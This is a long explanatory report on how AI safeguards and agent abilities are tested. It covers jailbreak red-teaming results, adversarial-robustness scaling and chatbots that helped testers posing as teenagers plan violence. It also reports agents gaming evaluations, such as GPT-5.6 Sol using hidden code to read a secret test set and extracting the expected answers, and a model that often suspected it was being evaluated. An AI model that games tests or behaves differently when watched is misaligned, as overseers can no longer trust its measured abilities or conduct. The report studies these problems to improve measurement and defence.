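OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and, by Brinsa's account, concluded that three fell short of its current policy. That is a failure rate of 0.9%, which would look excellent on a test that scores each answer separately. But the investigators judged the conversation as a whole and got a viable plan out of it. The harmful content may have been spread over replies that each seemed acceptable, or OpenAI and the investigators may have different standards for what is acceptable.

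All four companies told the agency that they had improved their safeguards since the tests. Claude Fable 5, with its much broader classifiers, came out in June. Only a repeat of the tests would show how much these changes helped. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans hearings in January.

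### From one attempt to a hundred

Most of these tests assess a model only once. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, repeats its benchmarks on new releases and keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in training data. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models and uses jailbreaks meant to get help with chemical or biological weapons. The attacks include single messages and longer conversations. The score is the chance that one attempt gets a harmful answer.

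GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on the chemical test and 2.9% on the biological one. Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. All four numbers sound low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt is independent and has a 1.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.014)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.244 ≈ 76%

The table does the same for other scores, including the best and worst from Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, in which the attacks on the models came from people rather than from prepared prompts.

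| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, contest | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, contest | 11.4% | 70% | Over 99.9% |

Only the first column is measured. The others are what would happen if attempts were independent, and in practice they aren't.

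Suppose there are ten kinds of attack. Nine never work on a certain model, and the tenth works 14% of the time, so the average success rate is 1.4%. An attacker who picks one kind at random and tries it 100 times has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, while an attacker who tries each kind ten times has a 78% chance. The second attacker does better because their attempts are more varied, even though the average is 1.4% for both. A skilled attacker will do better still by noticing which attempts come close.

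Success in the contest was uneven. Over twelve days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each. They got 157,308 harmful answers, a rate of 2.8%. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Yet only 1,179 people, or 26%, succeeded. Many of the others probably gave up after a few messages. Those who succeeded averaged 133 harmful answers each, which suggests that people reused methods that worked.

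Account monitoring can lower an attacker's chance of success by cutting off their access. At 1.4% per attempt, someone whose account lasts for 20 independent attempts has a 25% chance of success instead of 76%, though they can open a new account. Gray Swan's scores don't include this last layer of protection, and the covert US tests give little reason to think it always acts in time.

### Harmless questions and open-weight models

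A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on all of these tests. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026, also tests whether models answer harmless requests. The index combines four public sets of questions with a new one that checks whether refusals survive common jailbreaking techniques, according to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026).

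Each model gets a refusal rate on harmful requests and a compliance rate on harmless requests about the same type of harm. The index averages the two and gives more weight to refusals. If refusals counted twice as much as compliance (these weights are invented), a model that refuses everything would score 67 out of 100, one that answers everything would score 33, and one that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones would score about 92.

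The weighting is a value judgement, and a different one could reorder models whose scores are close. The index also depends on harmful and harmless requests being easy to tell apart, so Artificial Analysis limits the first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and other subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement. These limits make the scores easier to defend, but they also exclude many of the requests where over-refusal is most likely, such as a security worker's question about a flaw in the company's own network.

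Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, and runs open-weight models on its own computers without any added classifiers. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which may screen requests and answers. If testers did the same, they might mistake the host's filters for the model's own safeguards. An attacker could avoid those filters by downloading the model and running it themselves.

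A closed model's score reflects both its refusal training and any classifiers its developer has added, while an open-weight model's score reflects only its refusal training. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, adding classifiers to refusal training cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. An open-weight model could therefore score much worse than a closed model with the same refusal training.

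That is the right comparison for someone who wants to know which model an attacker can misuse more easily. But the score understates the protection a hospital would have if it ran an open-weight model behind its own filters. It also overstates how well an open-weight model resists a determined attacker, because, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals. Developers can't fix copies already downloaded. The Institute's attacks on open-weight models took far less time than those on well-defended closed models, but about as long as those on the worst-defended closed ones.

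The Institute has seen early evidence for a different protection, which is to leave certain harmful material out of the training data so the model never learns it. It isn't yet clear how well this works or how much harmless knowledge the model would lose.

### Ordinary users and users at risk

Most people harmed through a chatbot will never have asked it about weapons, the risk that gets most of the attention. These users may be teenagers or people in distress, and they don't need a jailbreak if the chatbot answers them directly.

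The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten of the most popular chatbots while posing as two 13-year-olds, one in the US and one in Ireland. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the test covered more than 700 responses and that eight of the ten chatbots helped the supposed teenagers plan violent attacks. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every interaction. Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases. The investigation came out in March 2026, about two months before the government tests. The scenario is realistic, since ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada had used AI to plan mass shootings.

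These failures are in some ways worse than those in the weapons tests, because the chatbots should have been more careful with what appeared to be children's accounts. But the testers were adults posing as children, and they chose topics in order to find failures, so their results are a poor guide to how often real teenagers get such replies.

The evidence on self-harm has the same weakness. FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* reports that researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers got advice from ChatGPT on hiding an eating disorder, getting high and writing a suicide note. Replies like these should never reach a child, so a few examples are enough to prove a fault. They can't establish how common it is, or whether ChatGPT does better or worse than its competitors.

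A more useful study would send the same conversations to several chatbots many times and have clinicians judge the replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them. It would also need a better measure than the refusal rate. A chatbot should refuse to give the details of a bomb, but someone who mentions suicide needs a kind reply and a way to reach help, and a bare refusal could leave that person more alone. The Artificial Analysis index includes self-harm among its subjects, but a refusal rate doesn't distinguish a bare refusal from a good reply.

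Broad classifiers are also much harder to use for suicide than for weapons. Questions about suicide come from people in danger, but also from worried parents, nurses, students and people who have lost someone. A filter that blocked the subject would turn away many of the people it is meant to protect.

Gray Swan also tests for problems that build up during ordinary use, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (manipulative ways of steering them). A chatbot that agrees with everything could seriously harm someone with a delusion or an eating disorder without ever giving an answer that a weapons classifier would block.

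### Why the results differ

The tests used different attackers and different definitions of failure.

| Test | Attacker | What counts as failure | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Experts | A universal jailbreak | Biological and other misuse |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | A program that varies known attacks | An attack that works on over 75% of requests in a domain | Weapons, explosives and hacking |
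| GAO | Investigators posing as ordinary users | One viable plan | A bombing or a grid attack |
| Gray Swan, benchmarks | Prepared jailbreaks | One harmful answer | Chemical and biological weapons |
| IBTimes UK, on the teenage accounts | Researchers posing as 13-year-olds | Help with planning violence | Violent attacks |

The UK experts broke every system they tested, while FAR.AI failed to break Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are compatible because FAR.AI's program could only vary known attacks. The experts had needed a new attack to break the better-defended model in their timed comparison. A model with good defences against published attacks could well resist the program and still be broken by a specialist in a few hours.

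Claude and ChatGPT failed the covert US tests, while the newest Claude and GPT models did well in FAR.AI's. These results look harder to reconcile, but the US investigators tested the products before Fable 5 came out. They also needed only one plan from each chatbot, whereas FAR.AI needed an attack that worked on most of the requests in a whole domain. The investigators could also change course after every reply. Their prewritten prompts had failed on all four chatbots, so if they hadn't adapted, they would have reported that every safeguard held.

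This is a good reason to distrust any high score on a fixed list of prompts. Such a score overestimates how well a model will hold up against a person who keeps trying. These lists are still useful for comparing models or checking whether an update has made one worse, since they are inexpensive to run and every model gets the same prompts.

Different kinds of failure matter for different harms. Someone trying to make a biological weapon gains little from one lucky answer, so a universal jailbreak is the main danger in that case. A bombing takes less help than a biological weapon. For a teenager at risk, a single bad reply on the first attempt may be enough to cause harm. If a million such teenagers each had one conversation with a chatbot and it replied badly in 1% of them, 10,000 teenagers would get a bad reply, however many hours an expert would need to jailbreak the chatbot.

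## Task-based tests: how agents developed and what they can do

Testers give an agent a task and check the result, such as a changed file, a finished spreadsheet or a proof, whereas in safeguard tests they grade a chatbot's reply. Early agent tasks were small, such as finding a fact on the web or putting a mug on a desk in a simulation. In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics.

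### From a text browser to teams of agents

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search, click a link, find a phrase, scroll, quote a passage or answer. It learned these commands from about 6,000 recordings of people using the same browser, and then learned from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Raters preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. The browser let the model find facts that weren't in its parameters and cite sources that readers could check. But teaching it another tool this way would have taken thousands more recordings.

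*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) showed that a large model could carry out tasks with only a few examples in its prompt. Each example repeated a cycle of written thought, action and result, and today's agents still use essentially the same cycle. In a text simulation of household chores, Google's PaLM model completed 71% of tasks with the best set of examples, and 45% when the examples left out the thoughts. Writing thoughts down helped the model keep track of what it had done and change its plan. On encyclopaedia questions, the method did slightly worse than reasoning without a search tool, partly because unhelpful search results disrupted the model's reasoning.

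*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to use tools instead of relying on prompts. A model with 6.7 billion parameters inserted possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text. The team kept a call only if its result helped the model predict the words that followed, then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls. On one set of arithmetic problems, the model scored 40.4%, against 14.0% for GPT-3, which was 26 times as large. The benefit appeared only in models with about 775 million parameters or more.

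ChatGPT plugins brought tool use to a mass audience in March 2023. A company described its service in a standard format, OpenAI put the description in the model's prompt, and the model wrote requests to the service. The user still directed each exchange.

Auto-GPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released a week later, worked mostly without user input. Someone typed in a goal, and GPT-4 wrote a list of subtasks, worked through them and added more. The project became hugely popular but rarely finished anything useful. It repeated searches or split a task into ever smaller pieces. GPT-4's standard context window held about 8,000 tokens, so earlier results soon dropped out, and the model had little training in noticing that a plan was failing. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on 812 tasks on realistic copies of websites. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of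 the tasks, compared with 78% for people.

Agents are much more likely to finish long tasks if they can repair their mistakes. An agent that gets 5% of its steps wrong finishes a 50-step task 7.7% of the time if it never repairs a mistake, and 78% of the time if it repairs nine out of ten. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, attributes later progress mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

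Meanwhile, developers were making the connection between models and tools more reliable. In June 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling, for which it had trained its models to write requests in a format that ordinary software can read. The models still often made formatting errors in complicated requests. In August 2024 OpenAI began blocking any token that would break the format. On the company's own test, 100% of requests were then correctly formatted, compared with under 40% for an older GPT-4 model.

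In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, which let Claude 3.5 Sonnet operate programs made for people. The model received screenshots and returned mouse positions and keystrokes. It completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use on which people score about 72%. A month later Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Connecting 10 applications to 50 services takes 500 separate connectors without a standard, but only 60 adapters with one, because each application and each service needs a single adapter.

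Claude Code and Codex CLI followed in early 2025. Programming suited agents because most failures immediately appear as an error message or a failed test. Developers could also use those results as a reward in training. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini, released that April, to reason about when and how to use tools. Earlier systems had mostly relied on the prompt for this.

By 2026, developers were running agents in teams. The most extreme example is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. If every agent ran the whole time, they worked 880,000 hours in total, or about a century. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with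 Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

A team of agents can try many approaches at once, and one agent's failed attempts don't fill up another's context window. But, as with a small model's repeated attempts, there has to be a way to pick out the attempt that worked. In mathematics, a proof checker does this easily.

### How METR measures a time horizon

These systems differ so much in ability that no single set of questions suits them all. A test that WebGPT could partly pass would be trivial for GPT-6. METR addressed this by collecting tasks of very different difficulty and rating each by how long it takes a skilled person to complete.

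The standard suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to many hours of programming. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people timed on them as professionals with about five years' experience on average. These people get the same instructions and tools as the agents and try to finish quickly. A program marks the result.

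*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR determines the length of a task. Typically about four people attempt the task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If two people succeed, one in one hour and the other in four, the task length is two hours. For 29% of tasks, too few people succeeded or the times were unusable, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

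METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time and p is the agent's chance of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is how sharply success falls each time the task length doubles. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. For an invented model with α = 3.6, β = 0.6 and t in minutes, log₂(t) = 6, so the time horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes.

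The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. For 80%, the left side is ln(4), or 1.39, and the invented model's horizon falls to 13 minutes. At 99%, it is 19 seconds. The difficulty of measuring such a short horizon is a good reason to report 50%. METR would need a great many tasks lasting a few seconds, and people can't be timed precisely on such tasks. The tasks would also need to be nearly free of faults, since an agent can't reach 99% on a suite in which 2% of the tasks are impossible. METR also reports the 80% horizon and finds that it follows a similar trend.

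A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so trying a failed task again may not help.

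METR also excludes jobs that someone could easily divide up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, however long they take in total. The 880,000 agent-hours of the Navier–Stokes run therefore can't be converted to a time horizon.

### From one hour to 27

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 hour |
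| o3 | April 2025 | About 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Longest among public models, on new tasks | As of November 2026 | 27 hours |

The figures come from several versions of METR's analysis. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January after changing its tasks and software, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's inventors, uses the figure for Opus 4.5 as its example.

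By early 2026 the suite was running out of hard enough tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours and warns against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

METR responded with longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks in November and estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

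Growth is slower when calculated from the first and last figures alone. The horizon rose from 1 hour in March 2025, when METR published its first results, to 27 hours in November 2026. That is log₂(27) = 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would have reached 47 hours.

The two results differ partly because a fitted trend draws on many models, while the calculation from endpoints uses only two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting point, was ahead of the trend when it came out, which makes the growth after it look smaller. The two endpoints also come from different sets of tasks. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since 47 hours is only 1.7 times 27 and the interval for Opus 4.6 alone covers a factor of 12.

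In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that the doubling time fell from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days (4.4 months) in the first part of 2025.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, treating the human times as uncertain instead of exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some professionals fail are harder than the successful times suggest. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people,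 which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether a doubling means the same thing everywhere on the scale. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a person, and found almost no rise between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent that can do the 2-minute tasks can also do many of the 30-minute ones. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the progress between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models look more impressive than it was. The later growth, from one hour upwards, falls outside the 2-to-30-minute range.

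### Tests closer to paid work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how people use the chart. People share screenshots of it as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, although it measures software tasks. METR gives three reasons why an 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate every job: the tasks suit someone new to a project rather than an experienced colleague, they come from a few technical fields, and they have clear instructions and automatic marking.

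The Remote Labor Index tests agents on jobs that freelancers had been paid to do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, including architectural drawings, product animations, video games and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, and the average price was $632. The agent gets the client's brief and files. People compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

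In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Many of the other agents' submissions were incomplete or had corrupted files. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. On 240 projects, those rates correspond to 6 and about 39 projects.

By then, at least one public model had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, slightly longer than the median project, which would naively imply success on roughly half the projects. The subject matter probably explains much of the shortfall, since an agent can't test an animation the way it tests a program. The marking is also stricter, since a client may reject a whole project over one wrong dimension on a drawing.

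Agents' performance varies greatly with subject matter, even when the scoring is similar. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used existing benchmarks to estimate time horizons for other kinds of work. The horizons were an hour or more on many coding and reasoning benchmarks, but about two minutes on computer use. They rose exponentially in most domains, but an agent that was good in one domain could be very poor in another.

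Newer models still have trouble with office work that has no answer key. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work, with agents completing 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents, while the median researcher uses $2,400.

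These figures are valuable because they come from real tasks, but the researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. If the two kinds of job above were the only ones, an average of 46% would mean that 39% of the jobs were monitoring. If that share rose to 60%, the average would rise to 57% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who come to trust their agents may also give them harder work, which would hide some of the progress.

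Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. By Naam's figures, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work is about 12 minutes, while horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times longer for the same models. The benchmark figures are extrapolations rather than METR measurements, so the exact ratio is doubtful. Naam also acknowledges the objection that an 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible requests. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80%.

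The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. An agent that completes 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours has a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's new tasks. That supports Naam's view that real work is harder than benchmarks. It also means agents can do a great deal of real work if someone checks it.

People and agents usually work together, and tests can also measure how much an agent helps. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that took 8 hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a one-task pilot, and a script's speed is unusually easy to measure.

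### Larger models, reinforcement learning or better scaffolds?

A new agent usually combines a new model, more training and a rewritten scaffold, so its score can't show which of them helped. Some studies have changed only one of these at a time.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest experiment on scaffolds because it varied the scaffold while keeping the same model, GPT-4 Turbo. The model tried to fix 300 real software faults from SWE-bench, a collection in which hidden tests check each repair. It fixed 2.7% when given some relevant files and a single attempt, 11% when working in a loop with an ordinary command line, and 18% when working with commands designed for a language model, including an editor that rejected edits with syntax errors.

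Scaffolds seem to matter less now that developers train models to use tools. *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two developer-built products with METR's simpler scaffolds and found no significant advantage for either product. On self-contained tasks, any working scaffold may provide most of the benefit. A better one could still help with work that exceeds the context window or needs many agents.

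Reinforcement learning alone can have large effects. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that rewarding correct answers raised one model's score on a difficult mathematics exam from 15.6% to 71.0%, with no change in its size. In *DeepSWE* (2025), Agentica and Together AI used reinforcement learning to train an agent with 32 billion parameters. After 200 rounds, the share of faults it fixed in a checked version of SWE-bench rose from about 23% to 42% in the same scaffold.

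The starting model mattered too. DeepSeek's team applied similar training to a smaller model, also with 32 billion parameters, and it scored 47.0% on the mathematics exam, compared with 71.0% for DeepSeek's own larger model. The larger model has far more parameters in total but only slightly more active ones, so the two do similar amounts of arithmetic. The experiment suggests that reinforcement learning gets more out of a better base model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size because the two base models were trained on different data.

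OpenAI's models provide a rougher comparison. According to The Decoder, o1, o3 and o4-mini were all based on GPT-4o. The time horizon rose from about 9 minutes for GPT-4o to about 110 for o3, a 12-fold increase, apparently without a larger base model. Some of that increase was across the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, and o3 also writes out far more reasoning before each action. Even so, the increase is strong evidence that training done after the base model was built drove much of the progress in late 2024 and early 2025.

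Size alone helped less over the same period. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described in February 2025 as its largest chat model, had no comparable training in reasoning. In METR's tests, it performed between GPT-4o and o1. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote that neither much more reinforcement learning nor several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced a very large jump, and that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate.

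Epoch AI also found a hint that the gains are specific to what developers train for. On its measure that gave models no access to outside tools, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, progress did not speed up when it did on the others. That measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a real acceleration.

Scaffolds seem to have made a big difference at first, when models had not learned to act, and reinforcement learning later appears to have taught models much of what the scaffolds had supplied. It is harder to judge how much the larger base models of 2026 contributed. GPT-5.5 would be a good test, since its factual recall suggests an increase in size. But METR's older series doesn't include a time horizon for it, and outsiders don't know how its later training differed from GPT-5.4's.

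### Work without an answer key

Automatic marking can pass work that isn't ready to use. In a 2025 study of 18 tasks from real software projects, METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready for the project to adopt. The code lacked documentation, had too few tests of its own or was poorly written. Today's models are much stronger, but automatic marking still has this problem.

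METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models had improved on tasks that are hard to score. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested, and the 27-hour figure describes this work much better than it describes tasks that need judgement.

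### Cheating and test awareness

An agent can also earn a pass without doing the task. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run in the same scaffold. METR considers it cheating to exploit a bug in the test or use a method the task forbids. In one task, the model used code hidden in its trial submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test set. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

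The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR handled these runs. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, counting them as failures may penalise a model that could have solved the task honestly, and removing them changes the mix of tasks. The prompts in METR's scaffold may also have encouraged some of the cheating. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's summary, which still reported the problem prominently.

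Cheating makes agents' abilities harder to measure, but it is also informative. Finding a hidden answer in an unfamiliar system takes skill, and an agent that does so in a test might take similar shortcuts at work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes many earlier cases with GPT-5, which an AI system detected by reading the model's written reasoning. The same review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

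That kind of check works only if the written reasoning reveals what the model is doing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such a model might behave better in a test than it would at work, or hide an ability that its developers would restrict. The 96% figure doesn't establish that it did either. Testers would need to compare its behaviour when it considers that possibility with its behaviour when it doesn't, but they have few cases of the second kind.

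## Models of different sizes compared: whether scale strengthens safeguards

A larger model might be harder to misuse because it is better at interpreting its developer's rules. A small model may refuse a request for a weapon but answer it when someone presents it as a scene in a play, while a larger model may recognize the request in either form. But the larger model's abilities could also help an attacker who hides a request in a code or a long set of instructions, since this works only if the model can follow them, and a small model may fail to. A larger model also gives more useful help once its safeguards have failed.

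These ideas are hard to test because models that differ in size usually differ in other ways too. Larger models tend to be newer and often come from companies that spend more on safety. The cleanest comparisons therefore use a model family, a set of models of different sizes that one developer built in similar ways.

### Within one model family

An early comparison of model sizes, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), found that models trained on human feedback became harder to red-team as they grew, while the other types did not. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2022 paper's overall link between size and resistance to red-teaming as weak and notes that three sizes are too few to establish a clear trend.

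Howe's team, mostly at FAR.AI, tested a much wider range of model sizes, with Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The researchers turned most of them into classifiers that sort text into two groups, such as spam and ordinary email, so that it would be obvious whether an attack had worked. In the main attack, a program added ten tokens to the end of a text and kept changing them until the classifier gave the wrong answer. The results included only texts that the classifier had judged correctly before the attack, so its ordinary mistakes didn't count as successful attacks.

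Among models without safety training, larger ones were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack worked almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

The team also sent harmful requests to the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had undergone safety training. Among these models, each larger one was harder to break than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from the same safety training.

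The next experiment supports this explanation. In adversarial training, a program attacks a model, adds the attacked texts to its training data, retrains it and attacks the new version. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but more compute in total. For example, if one model is 100 times larger than another and needs a third as many rounds (both numbers are invented), each round uses about 100 times as much compute, so the total is still about 33 times higher.

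Larger models also resisted attacks better when the attack changed. After training the models against attacks that added tokens at the end of a text, the researchers moved the added tokens to a point 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model resisted them reliably. Attackers can choose methods that the developer hasn't trained against, so the ability to resist new attacks may matter more than resistance to a familiar one.

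Attackers can also use more compute. For every size tested, doubling the compute for adversarial training less than doubled the compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate. If each doubling multiplied the attacker's compute by 1.4, for example, ten doublings would multiply the defender's by 1,024 and the attacker's by only 29. The balance did shift towards the defender in larger models, and Howe and colleagues think a large enough model could take more compute to attack than to defend. That is a long extrapolation from Pythia models sorting spam, since Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest of them.

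Later results are less consistent. *JailBound* (2026) reports that a mid-sized model was the most vulnerable in each of three families: Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (9 billion) and Gemma (12 billion). The Qwen2.5 result seems to contradict Howe and colleagues, who found the 14-billion-parameter version the hardest to break of those they tested.

The two studies used different attacks, which could explain the conflict. Among small models, *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no overall correlation between size and attack success (ρ = +0.11, where +1 would mean that a larger model was always easier to break). But for two attacks written in meaningful language, the correlations were +0.44 and +0.50. The researchers think larger models are more likely to go along with such prompts because they understand them better. A larger model could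 therefore be more vulnerable to a well-written story even if it is better at ignoring ten meaningless tokens.

In the same study, resistance to attacks was more clearly linked to the amount of training text than to model size. Models trained on more text were harder to break with simple attacks, including plain harmful requests (ρ = −0.49). Those models may also have been newer and had better safety training, so the extra text may not be the cause.

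Size also affects what an attacker gains from bypassing a model's safeguards. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken, so a developer's safety argument shouldn't assume that a jailbreak will degrade the model's answers.

### Small and large classifiers

A developer can also choose the size of the classifier that checks a chatbot's traffic. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly downloadable classifiers on 935 harmful prompts and 510 harmless ones. The larger version of IBM's Granite Guardian classified 81.0% of prompts correctly and the smaller one 55.5%, but the two came from different releases, so they differed in more than size. In LlamaGuard 3 and ShieldGemma, the smaller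 version classified more prompts correctly than the larger one from the same release.

| Classifier | Parameters | All prompts judged correctly | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 | 1 billion | 59.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 8 billion | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 62.4% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 54.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% |

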